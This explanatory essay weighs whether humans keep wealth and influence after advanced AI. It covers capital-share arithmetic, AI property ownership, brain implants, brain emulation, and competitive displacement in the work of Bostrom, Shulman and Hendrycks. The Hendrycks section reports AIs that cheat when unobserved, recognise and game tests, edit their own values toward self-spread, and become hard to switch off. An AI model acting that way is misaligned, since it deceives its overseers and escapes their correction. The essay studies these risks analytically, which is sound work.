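An owner's share of total wealth stays the same if r − c = g, where r is the annual rate of return on her wealth, c is the fraction of her wealth she spends each year, and g is the economy's annual growth rate. This assumes that total wealth grows at the same rate as the economy.

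Suppose the economy grows by 20% a year and a family has $1 million. If the family earns 25% and spends 5%, its wealth also grows by 20%, and it keeps its share of the economy while this continues. A second family also starts with $1 million and spends 5%, but it earns only 22% because it has no access to the best investments. Its wealth grows by 17% a year. After 30 years it has $111 million and spends more than $5 million a year, but its share has fallen by more than half. After a century it has 8% of the share it started with. Unless prices have risen enormously, this family is very rich, but it matters less and less.

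If people own everything, humanity as a whole can't lose its share of wealth by spending, as a single family can. More spending would just leave less to invest, so the whole economy would grow more slowly. The human share can fall only if something else also accumulates wealth, such as AIs that own property. Those AIs wouldn't need to spend money on food or holidays. An AI that started with $1 million, earned 25% a year and reinvested all of it would be almost eight times as rich as the first family after 50 years.

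Very fast growth would also make people with modest savings far richer than people with slightly less. Suppose wages have disappeared, all savings double every month as Hanson's economy does, and living expenses of $5,000 are due at the start of each month. Somebody with $12,000 pays her bills, and the remaining $7,000 grows to $14,000. A month later she has $18,000, and by the end of the year she has $8.2 million. Her neighbour, who started with $9,000, has $8,000 after one month, $6,000 after two and $2,000 after three, so he can't pay for the fourth.

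### People who own little or nothing

Many people today would be in the neighbour's position. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. About 42% hold no shares, and the poorer half of households own 1% of publicly traded shares.

Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half owns. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost the worst asset to hold in an automated economy, since nobody can use it to make robots or chips. A boom in land prices might not help its owner much either. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so a buyer pays mostly for the building and the neighbours rather than the land.

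In *Life after work*, Barnett and colleagues accept that people with negligible capital might "perhaps even starve". They think this is unlikely for citizens of rich democracies, where social spending has risen over the past century from less than 10% of national income to between 15% and 35%. They compare humanity after automation with the citizens of Qatar, who make up 6% of the country's workforce and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month.

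Mechanize, the automation company that published the essay, has an obvious interest in making this look attractive. The comparison with Qatar does show that a small group can live very well on other people's work. But Qatar's citizens have a state that reserves most benefits for them and can send migrant workers home. The dispute is about whether people would still have that kind of control over a much larger machine workforce.

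Most people don't live in rich democracies. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines and methods that make their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to stop once machines no longer need workers. Each country's income per person would then depend roughly on how much capital it started with. Natural resources would help only a little, because they account for about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own a large part of them, including about half of those in South Africa.

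Charity could reach these countries if growth were fast enough. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* supposes that American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to foreigners. Their wealth would have to double 16 times before that 1% could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take 16 months if their wealth doubled every month, but 240 years if it doubled every 15 years.

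### Inequality among the owners

Trammell and Patel focus mainly on how wealth would be divided among people. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers. As the rich accumulated machines, each additional machine earned less and wages rose. They compare the rich to owners of oases in a desert. If the owners all keep digging new wells, water becomes so cheap that they earn less and everyone else benefits. Once robots can work without people, their owners can keep accumulating them without driving down their own returns, and inequality stops correcting itself.

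Inequality wouldn't necessarily grow forever. If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, inequality would settle at some high level. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest 0.95 as an illustration of where it might settle after full automation.

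Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why the distribution of wealth would freeze. Nobody could get rich by founding a company, because AIs would be better founders. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate.

But equally good advice doesn't help people who can't buy what the adviser recommends. In the United States, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. When most of a firm's value lies in secret technology, outsiders struggle to judge the firm's worth, so it raises money from large investors who can afford to investigate. Small savers are then in the same position as the family that earned 22%.

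In the long run, Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to belong to people who started out rich, saved nearly all their income and took the right amount of risk. An investor who stakes everything on each venture will eventually lose it all, while one who takes no risks falls behind. They conclude that little except a steep, worldwide tax on capital could stop this.

The gap in returns is real today, and it would be surprising if automation closed it completely. How much it would widen is uncertain. Trammell and Patel admit that AI could make it easier to value private firms and to pool small savings. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) scrutinizes two claims, that the labour share will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. He found it hard to separate the parts of Trammell and Patel's argument, such as how fast equipment wears out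 and who ultimately pays a tax. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains more broadly that economic debates on AI often leave key assumptions unstated.

Trammell and Patel's most important assumption is that AI entrepreneurs are capital, which people own and leave to their heirs. A commenter on their essay, who writes as one of the people behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that AIs will probably end up owning the capital. The human share would then fall to roughly zero, and it would hardly matter which humans held most of it.

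### Would AIs become owners too?

Barnett expects AIs to own a great deal, and this doesn't alarm him. In online comments, he predicts that people will become economically obsolete after AGI, but peacefully. They would live as retired people do now, by trading property and government benefits for what they need. In a discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he added that each of us is already helpless against the rest of society combined, but that we seldom worry about it because the law protects us. He thinks laws could protect humans from AIs in the same way.

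Ian Turner, replying in that discussion, asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. Barnett had partly answered this elsewhere, arguing that AIs would inherit laws and traditions from people and could discuss them with people, whereas our institutions don't descend from any that animals built. He also doubts that a billion copies of an AI would act as one, since a coup takes coordination.

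Turner also asked whether AIs that earned better returns than people would eventually own all the capital. Under the formula for keeping a share, they would come to own nearly all of it unless they also spent more. People could avoid this by hiring AIs to manage their savings, but only if those AIs were loyal and charged small fees.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024), the blogger Beren Millidge doubts that people could keep their share even if they started with all the capital and nobody used force. He compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who owned farmland when factories became the better investment. Buying a little of everything would not have saved the aristocrats, because most growth in such periods comes from new firms, and even today no fund can buy into every start-up. Some new firms also need so little outside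 money that their founders keep most of the value.

Beren thinks people would lose wealth relative to AIs even if they had a monopoly on capital. A landlord who knows what a field yields can charge a tenant farmer nearly all of it. But if an industrialist wants to build a factory on the field, only he knows what it will earn, so he can pay less rent than he could afford and keep the difference. In the same way, AIs that knew more than the people they dealt with could keep a little of the gain from each deal and reinvest it.

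Beren argues that losing even a small part of their share to newcomers in each round of growth would eventually dilute the original owners almost completely, because the losses compound. If they lose 1% of their share each round, half of it is gone after 69 rounds. He believes newcomers probably take more than half of new value in practice. If the original owners lost half of their share each round, they would have less than 1% of it left after seven rounds.

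But he gives no data for that estimate, and how fast people lose their share depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is one doubling of the economy, a 1% leak would take about 1,000 years to halve the human share if the economy doubles every 15 years, and less than six years if it doubles every month. The calculation also leaves out any leak back to people. If AIs also lost 1% of their share to people each round, for instance by paying rent for human-owned land, the two shares would drift towards half each.

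A more basic difficulty is that industrialists could own property. If the law treats an AI as property, whatever it gains in a deal belongs to its owner. Wealth lost in such deals then moves from some people to others, which is the problem Trammell and Patel describe. Beren's mechanism requires AIs that hold wealth of their own, in law or in practice. He accepts this, and proposes preventing any population of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

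He also sees little direct profit in building such AIs, though he expects competition to push them towards more autonomy. Some readers of the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* were less hopeful. One pointed out that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't, so firms will want AIs that can. Another thought people would keep most of their capital if developers could align AIs without making them less competitive. This would be like aristocrats who owned a third of the land also having a third of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

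Under Assadi's proposal, an AI with property has a reason to defend property rights, including ours. But it can also save, and it may save more than we do. People who took his advice might therefore lower the risk of sudden expropriation while their share of wealth slowly declined.

Barnett and Beren agree on more than one might expect. Beren thinks almost everyone could become far richer than today while the human share of wealth shrinks towards zero over decades or even centuries. He thinks human political power on Earth would probably last longer than economic power. In the long run, he thinks human survival depends on how hard AIs compete with one another and whether they want the same resources as people, such as energy. Barnett expects people who don't upgrade their minds to become an ever smaller force in the world, and he doesn't claim that people will own everything or control the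 legal system for ever. He would rather see people join the AIs than cling to control over them.

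## The view that people can keep up through enhancement or brain emulation

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that people would merge with their technology. Tiny robots in the brain would connect neurons to computers, and the machine part of each mind would gradually do most of the thinking. If he is right, it is a mistake to compare the growth of digital systems with the growth of humanity, because people can become part of those systems.

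Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. He wants to treat paralysis first, but Fortune reported that he sees this as a step towards a device that gives healthy people superpowers. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Silicon Valley expects human and artificial intelligence to then become one.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a specific person that reacts to virtual hunger or a virtual inbox just as the original would. He thinks such digital people are almost certainly feasible. He also accepts that "humans as we know them" would no longer be the main force in the world, so in his scenario people would stay relevant mainly by becoming digital.

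There are four ways to join, and they differ in which part of a person's work they speed up.

### Working with AI tools

The easiest way to keep up, already available, is to hand drafting, searching, calculation and programming to an AI system. The person still works at the speed of an ordinary brain when deciding what to ask for, reading the output, judging whether it is right and persuading colleagues.

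METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which gives some idea of the gain. But the estimate covers one company with unusually good access to AI, and it measures what staff and machines achieve together, so the pace could double even if the machines did nearly everything and the staff understood less each month.

The work that people still do themselves limits how much AI can speed them up. Suppose a report takes a consultant 40 hours, and she spends four of them working out what the client needs and checking the draft. If an AI does the other 36 hours' work instantly, the report still takes four hours. She is now ten times as fast, and a better AI can't make her any faster unless she hands over some of the work she does in those four hours.

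In general, let f be the fraction of a task that must pass through an unaccelerated brain, and let machines do the rest s times as fast as a person. Then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/f, however large s becomes. This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule about computers with many processors. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) applies the law to minds that run on such computers.

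| Fraction that needs a human brain | Speed-up if machines are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if machines are 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If machines are 1,000 times as fast as people, a firm that uses no people could finish about 100 reports while the consultant finishes one. She can narrow the gap by checking less, which lowers f, but she then has less chance to change the result.

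### Setting goals instead of processing every step

One reply is that people in charge have never processed every step. A couple might spend ten hours with an architect planning a house that builders then spend thousands of hours on, and the house is still the couple's.

Sotala cites a finding from computing that supports this reply. When people get more processors, they tend to take on larger problems rather than solve the old ones faster, and the part that can't be divided among processors stays about the same size. The consultant could likewise keep spending four hours on each project but take on projects with 36,000 hours of machine work instead of 36. The formula doesn't limit the size of the projects.

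As the amount of work grows, she controls less of its detail. Each hour of her attention used to cover nine hours of other work, and now it covers 9,000. The system has to guess what she would have wanted on every point she didn't mention. The couple can see that the kitchen is on the wrong side of the house, but she can't look through 36,000 hours of analysis, so she has to rely on a summary, probably from the same system that did the work.

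But the amount of human input is a poor measure of influence, because a "no" can stop a project of any size. People can keep a lot of influence by setting goals when they know what they want in advance and can tell whether they got it. For example, a city can demand clean air and measure the results. Setting goals works less well when people find out what they want by doing the work, as a parliament does when it argues over the drafts of a law. It also requires a well-aligned AI representative to decide what the goals leave unspecified.

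### Brain implants

An implant might speed up the slow process of conveying what a person intends. Electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, pick up signals when a person tries to speak or move, and software turns them into words or cursor movements.

The longest home study of a speech implant followed Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2023 a surgeon placed four arrays with 256 electrodes in his brain. For the first 280 days, researchers came to his home two to four times a week to set up the system, then taught his caregivers to do it. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He rated 79% of his sentences as correct or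 mostly correct and was able to correct 13%, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). UC Davis Health (2026) puts his total at nearly two million words.

Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people in the BrainGate trial who typed by attempting finger movements, which software matched to keys. The faster of the two made errors in 1.6% of words. However, Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* notes that this person could still speak, and speech is normally several times as fast.

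Neuralink reports higher typing speeds than BrainGate, but these are the company's own figures. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) take them from its January 2026 announcement, when Neuralink had 21 participants. Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. One participant in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* reached 2.9 bits per second.

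The table compares these rates with Neuralink's benchmarks of 140 words a minute for ordinary conversation and 8 to 10 bits per second for an ordinary mouse.

| Device | Whose result | Rate | Compared with an able-bodied person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant | Harrell, on average | 56 words a minute | 40% of conversational speed |
| BrainGate finger typing | Faster of two people | 22 words a minute | 16% of conversational speed |
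| Neuralink finger typing | Fastest participants | 40 words a minute | 29% of conversational speed |
| Cursor from speech cortex | One person | 2.9 bits per second | About a third of a mouse |
| Neuralink cursor | One of the fastest participants | Over 10 bits per second | Slightly better than a mouse |

Brain implants can restore a great deal of relevance to someone who can't move or speak. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, used to operate a computer with a stick in his mouth and felt that he only used up his family's resources. Since getting the implant, he has gone back to studying neuroscience. A healthy person would gain almost nothing from one, because she can already talk and use a mouse.

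The evidence also comes from very few people. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found 15 studies of implants that penetrate the cortex, covering 29 cases. None of the patients had working movement in their limbs. In November 2026 Neuralink, which by then had more than 30 participants, said American regulators had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant remains experimental. The trial will test how well people with ALS control digital devices and whether the implant stays safe (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026), but not whether it enhances anyone.

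Musk expects future data rates to beat past records by orders of magnitude, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The hardware might allow this. Paradromics, a rival company, claims more than 200 bits per second for its device in its *Clinical Study*. That benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, but the rate in use also depends on how quickly a person can think of something to send.

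Even a perfect implant would speed up the consultant's work only slightly. If she types for a tenth of her four hours, an implant that made typing instant would cut her time to 3.6 hours and raise her maximum speed-up from 10 to about 11. To help much more, the implant would have to take over some of the thinking. Sotala mentions a proposal for an "exocortex", a device that connects to the brain and gradually takes over the work of the cortex. Nobody has built one, and it would be closer to brain emulation than to anything in the trials.

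### Biological enhancement

Drugs, gene editing and embryo selection might give people better memories or sounder judgement. They would improve people's decisions in the slow part of the work but would hardly speed it up, because nerve cells can signal only so fast. If they somehow doubled the speed of the consultant's brain, her upper limit would rise from 10 to 20, but she still couldn't copy herself.

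So far, the effects of enhancement are small. Stimulants help tired people more than rested ones. Some American companies offer to rank parents' embryos by predicted intelligence, but genetic predictions explain only a small part of the differences in intelligence between people. Most countries forbid the birth of children from edited embryos.

Any change to embryos also takes a long time to matter. Sotala estimates that nearly two decades, or even three, pass between birth and productive work, so children conceived now would start work around 2050. Embryo selection could still make a difference over several generations if AI progress stalled, but it can't help people keep up with machines that improve every few months.

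### What emulation would add

Of the four routes, only emulation could remove the slow biological brain altogether. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run, we would probably have to give up our biological core entirely. Small differences in speed matter too. Sotala points out that a mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month each year.

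Emulation could also partly solve the consultant's supervision problem. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky imagines digital people who run thousands or millions of times as fast as we do and make temporary copies of themselves. A digital consultant could send out 100 copies to read all the analysis and have each report back. A copy could then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly and cheaply. However, running faster would not speed up factories, crops or conversations with biological people.

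But a faster mind wouldn't necessarily have more influence. Karnofsky points out that whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited control over that person. If server owners could run whatever they liked, they could force digital copies of people to work or use them in experiments. Digital people would need enforceable rights before their speed gave them any influence. This is a harder condition than any that biological people face, since nobody can pause a biological worker or restore her to an earlier state.

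### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both produce the same outputs as a brain, but an emulation also reproduces, at some chosen level of detail, what causes those outputs inside the brain. For example, a language model trained on your diary might write in your style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. An emulation would recall the memory if your brain still held it, and would otherwise find that it was gone.

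To build an emulation, scientists need a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of how its neurons behave, and a computer model that combines the two. The table shows what they have for each of the five species the assessment covers.

| Species | Wiring map | Simultaneous recordings | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half of all neurons | Brain and body models that reproduce basic behaviours |
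| Adult fruit fly | Complete and proofread | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Models of some circuits, such as those for eye movement |
| Mouse | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Simplified networks of nearly human size |

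The human simulations in the last row are feasibility tests of the hardware and don't reproduce anyone's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat a high-fidelity emulation of a worm, a fly or a young fish as a goal for the field.

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost $8.6 trillion even at the zebrafish price, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The raw images would fill more than two zettabytes, though the best compression methods might shrink this more than a hundredfold. Costs could keep falling, since a dead brain doesn't move and can be scanned slowly.

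Recording the activity of a living brain is harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and physical limits make this extremely difficult in mammals. Scientists would therefore have to work out from the wiring how each neuron behaves, which they can't do yet. Most wiring maps leave out the molecules that determine how strongly neurons affect one another. It also isn't clear which biological details an emulation needs.

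Sotala could cite a 2008 roadmap suggesting that brain emulation might be feasible by mid-century. Progress since then makes a complete map of a mouse brain look realistic, but gives little reason to expect a working human emulation by any particular date. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

### AI may come first

Karnofsky argues that AI advances this century could quickly lead to digital people. AI has already reduced the human labour needed to trace neurons, so it is reasonable to expect more help of this kind. If AI systems could do the work of millions of neuroscientists, research that would otherwise take decades might take a few years.

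But in that case, AI that can do most of the world's work arrives before anyone can upload, and people have only tools, implants and their savings in the meantime. If their income stayed constant while the economy doubled every year, their share of all income would fall about a thousandfold in ten years. Owners whose wealth grew with the economy could keep their share, but through ownership rather than enhancement.

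Somebody must also want to build the emulations. Firms would have less reason to pay for them if they already had AI workers that cost less to run. Sotala lists estimates of the processing power a mind needs. They start at 10^18 operations a second for an emulation, while some for an AI designed from scratch are 10^14 or lower. These estimates are old guesses, but an AI has an obvious advantage because its designers needn't reproduce the biology. If firms didn't pay for emulations, people would have to buy uploading for themselves or governments would have to provide it, and competition from cheaper minds might later displace the uploads.

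### Would the upload be you?

Uploading counts as persistence only if the upload is conscious and is the same person as before. Chalmers treats these as separate questions.

Some philosophers think that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think that any system with the right causal organisation can be, and Chalmers leans towards their view. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when a single chip went in or fade while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible, so he concludes that her consciousness would remain. The argument is strong if a chip can imitate a neuron perfectly, which he admits is an assumption.

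Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed. BioDave goes home to his family, while DigiDave wakes up on a server. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave isn't. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original is alive, why would killing the original turn him into Dave? On the other hand, suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with digital parts each month. He presumably survives each operation, so after 100 months he is fully digital and still Dave.

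Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He is more optimistic than not about surviving a scan that destroys the brain, but he would hesitate to have one. Other philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey, 38% leaned towards saying that a person survives if a machine destroys her and rebuilds her from new matter, while 31% leaned towards saying that she dies.

Research is heading towards the more doubtful method, since scientists map the brain's wiring by slicing up a dead brain. Gradual uploading would need tiny devices to record how each living neuron behaves, the kind of recording that is hardest in a large brain. A harmless scan would leave the biological original, BioDave, alive but as slow as before. His digital copy, DigiDave, might keep up with the machines, and BioDave would have to hope that DigiDave acted on his behalf.

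### Who could join, and when

Chalmers notes that people with enough money or suitable insurance can already have their brains frozen in the hope of uploading later. If uploading were expensive at first, the rich would upload first, and they would gain other advantages besides an early start.

Getting access late could matter more for uploading than it did for mobile phones, because uploads can multiply. People who bought a phone late ended up with much the same phone as everyone else. But if the first upload's copies doubled in number every year, someone who could afford the procedure only 20 years later would join as one mind alongside about a million copies of the first. The early uploads might also have set permanent rules by then. Karnofsky warns that the founders of a digital community could program its environment so that nobody could ever remove them from power. He thinks the same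 technique could permanently protect basic rights, which would help latecomers if the founders chose to do so.

Public funding could widen access, but it wouldn't help people who believe that an upload is only a copy. They would expect uploading to kill them, so they would refuse it and have to rely on the uploads and AIs to leave them enough to live on.

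## The view that competition would displace enhanced and emulated people too

Uploading would let people copy themselves and think at machine speed, but it would also let them edit themselves. An upload who never wants to hear music might get more work done than one who does, and could spend the extra pay on more copies. In his 2004 essay, Bostrom fears that if such changes went on for long enough, the winners might have nothing left in them that we care about.

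Bostrom calls it Panglossian to trust evolution to keep improving things. One problem is that past success might have been luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any observers would live on one of the others and look back on a long record of progress. A more important problem for his argument is that traits that were useful in the past might stop being useful.

### The mindless outsourcers

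In Bostrom's first scenario, technicians learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload who needs her accounts done rents an arithmetic module instead of maintaining her own. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an "executive" module that scans her goals and runs her personal life. Uploads who insist on doing their own arithmetic enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted.

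Rented modules might eventually do everything, and perhaps nothing in the system would be conscious. Most people already think that a multinational, however complex, isn't conscious and matters only because of the people in it. Bostrom imagines a society full of things like multinationals, with great wealth but no people to enjoy it.

Competition might not displace enhanced and emulated people if whole minds work better than bundles of parts. A language module, for example, may be much more useful when paired with the arithmetic module it developed with. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to be confident in it, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Chalmers's argument that people would stay conscious through gradual uploading does not apply to outsourcing mental functions, because it assumes that each chip does exactly what the old neuron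 did, and outsourcing changes how the parts work together. But nobody knows which arrangements are conscious, so the claim that the efficient ones would not be is also a guess.

### All work and no fun

The workers in the second scenario are conscious, but they do only dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, love, dancing and friendship become rare or disappear.

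We enjoy these things because the tastes behind them helped our ancestors to reproduce, but those tastes may not help in a different environment. Bostrom points out that our tastes already fail to maximise our offspring. If they did, men would be eager to donate to sperm banks. Given enough time, selection would favour people who want large families. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children on average. Biological change takes many generations, but uploads could go through many generations in a year.

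*Technology will destroy human nature* uses a 1967 experiment to illustrate how much selection can strip away. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. After 74 generations the strand had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because shorter strands copied faster. The paper compares this to people who drop whatever they no longer need. The comparison exaggerates the danger, since the RNA only had to reproduce, while an upload has to satisfy customers. But customers who hire an upload to do their accounts won't pay for its sense of humour, so competition could still remove traits like that.

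Jokes and songs might survive as a way to show off. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a large tail, so the tail proves the bird's health, and human wit may work in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much. A lot of display exists to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly instead of judging it by its displays. And some display has little value in itself, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed vast wealth to outdo their rivals.

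It is less clear that the workers would be miserable. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists "more joy in their work" and "more fear of underperforming" as two ways in which digital minds might adapt to their jobs. If joyful and fearful workers produce the same output, competition favors neither, and whoever designs the minds could choose the joyful kind.

### The cost of doing anything besides growing

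Suppose one lineage of uploads puts everything into growth and doubles N times. A second lineage gives up a fraction d of its growth rate to do other things. While the first grows 2^N-fold, the second grows 2^((1−d)N)-fold. Dividing the second by the first gives

size relative to the rival = 2^(−dN)

If d is 10%, the second lineage falls to half the size of its rival after ten of the rival's doublings. How soon that happens depends on how fast the rival doubles.

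| Growth given up | Rival's doublings until the lineage is half its size | If the rival doubles every month | If it doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8 years | 1,500 years |
| 10% | 10 | 10 months | 150 years |
| 50% | 2 | 2 months | 30 years |

People would have centuries to notice and respond to a small disadvantage at the slow rate, but at the fast rate a government might not finish drafting a law in time.

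A lineage can fall behind its rival and still grow. After the rival's ten doublings, the lineage that gave up 10% of its growth is 512 times its original size. Bostrom says a group can be "outcompeted" in two senses. It can run out of resources and die out, or it can keep its numbers while its share of the world keeps shrinking. He thinks the second would still be a disaster, because the fast growers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

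A group could also avoid the disadvantage by waiting. Assadi describes groups that compete as hard as anyone at first and turn to what they value once they are safe from rivals. Their d in the formula is zero until then. But they might never feel safe, or centuries of only competing might change what they want.

### Copies that accept deletion

For ems, living an ordinary life could reduce output by far more than 10%. Suppose an employer saves a copy of an em programmer when she is at her best. For each short task, he starts a fresh copy from the saved one, collects the result and deletes the copy that did the work. None of the copies gets tired or needs to sleep. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on work that takes less than about an hour.

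Most people would try to escape deletion. But some emulated people might regard it as no worse than forgetting a night out, and others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulated people who are willing to sacrifice themselves for its aims. Such a group could teach a million copies by different methods, use the best one as the template for the next million and delete the rest. It could also keep its members loyal, because short-lived copies have little chance to change their minds.

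A superorganism could outbid the em accountant whose pay has fallen to her running costs of $2,000 a year. If it gets three times as much work out of the same hardware, it can pay up to $6,000 a year for that hardware. An em who refuses deletion and lives on her wages can't match that, so she loses her place on the server. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily come to dominate an unregulated market. A country could ban them, but it would fall behind countries that didn't, perhaps quickly, since he thinks em economies might double in weeks. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight, because even if a war killed 90% of their members, they could replace the dead as soon as they had rebuilt the hardware.

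This argument is convincing if wages are at subsistence and emulated people do most of the work. It has little bearing on a world where other AI does the work more cheaply, because then nobody would earn much by copying human brains.

### Whether selection applies to designed AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends the argument to AI systems that were never human. It relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population differ (variation), later members resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some kinds spread faster than others (differential growth). None of these conditions requires genes, and web browsers meet all three. Google's Chrome spread while Microsoft's Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft's newer browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

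AI systems meet the conditions too, even when people design them and the law restricts them. Companies adapt models to different customers, build new models from the designs and data of old ones, and make more of whatever sells. But we can infer from this only that some traits will spread, not which ones.

Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI only not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. Companies are also more likely to keep an AI that their everyday operations depend on, because it would be difficult to switch off.

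But his definition of selfishness is broad, covering any behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. An AI that takes somebody's job will often qualify. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even counts AIs that help people build smarter AIs which happen to be harder to understand. If so much counts as selfish, the prediction that selfish AIs will spread is partly a prediction that people will buy useful ones. Showing that these AIs would turn against their users requires a further argument.

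Law and design can also change which traits spread. Imagine 90 copies of an honest AI and 10 of a cheating one. Over a year, customers replace each honest copy with two and each cheating copy with three.

| What people do | Honest copies | Cheating copies | Cheating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Nothing | 180 | 30 | 14% |
| Regulators find and remove half of the cheating copies | 180 | 15 | 8% |
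| Developers make a third of the cheating copies honest | 190 | 20 | 9.5% |

In the last two rows, cheating becomes rarer even though cheating AIs sell better. Developers can correct AIs between generations, so selection needn't be as strong among AIs as it is in nature.

Both remedies depend on finding the cheats. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that kept emissions low during tests but not on the road. An AI that could recognise a test might do the same, and removing the cheats that inspectors catch would then favour the ones they can't. He also argues that competition has already made AI less safe, because companies moved from programs with rules that people could read, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to systems that nobody fully understands. This shows that buyers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they would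 accept systems that harm them.

Hendrycks thinks that if AIs could edit their own values, the most competitive ones would end up valuing their own spread above everything else. That would be much like Bostrom's outcome, except that no human mind would have been involved at any stage.

### Limits, niches and late enforcement

No population can double forever. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even a population that started as one atom could double only about 266 times. After a lineage had doubled that many times, a rival that started at the same size but grew 1% more slowly would still be about a sixth as large. One that grew 10% more slowly would be about a hundred-millionth as large. So limits to growth protect people whose way of life slows their growth only slightly, but not people who want half their time off.

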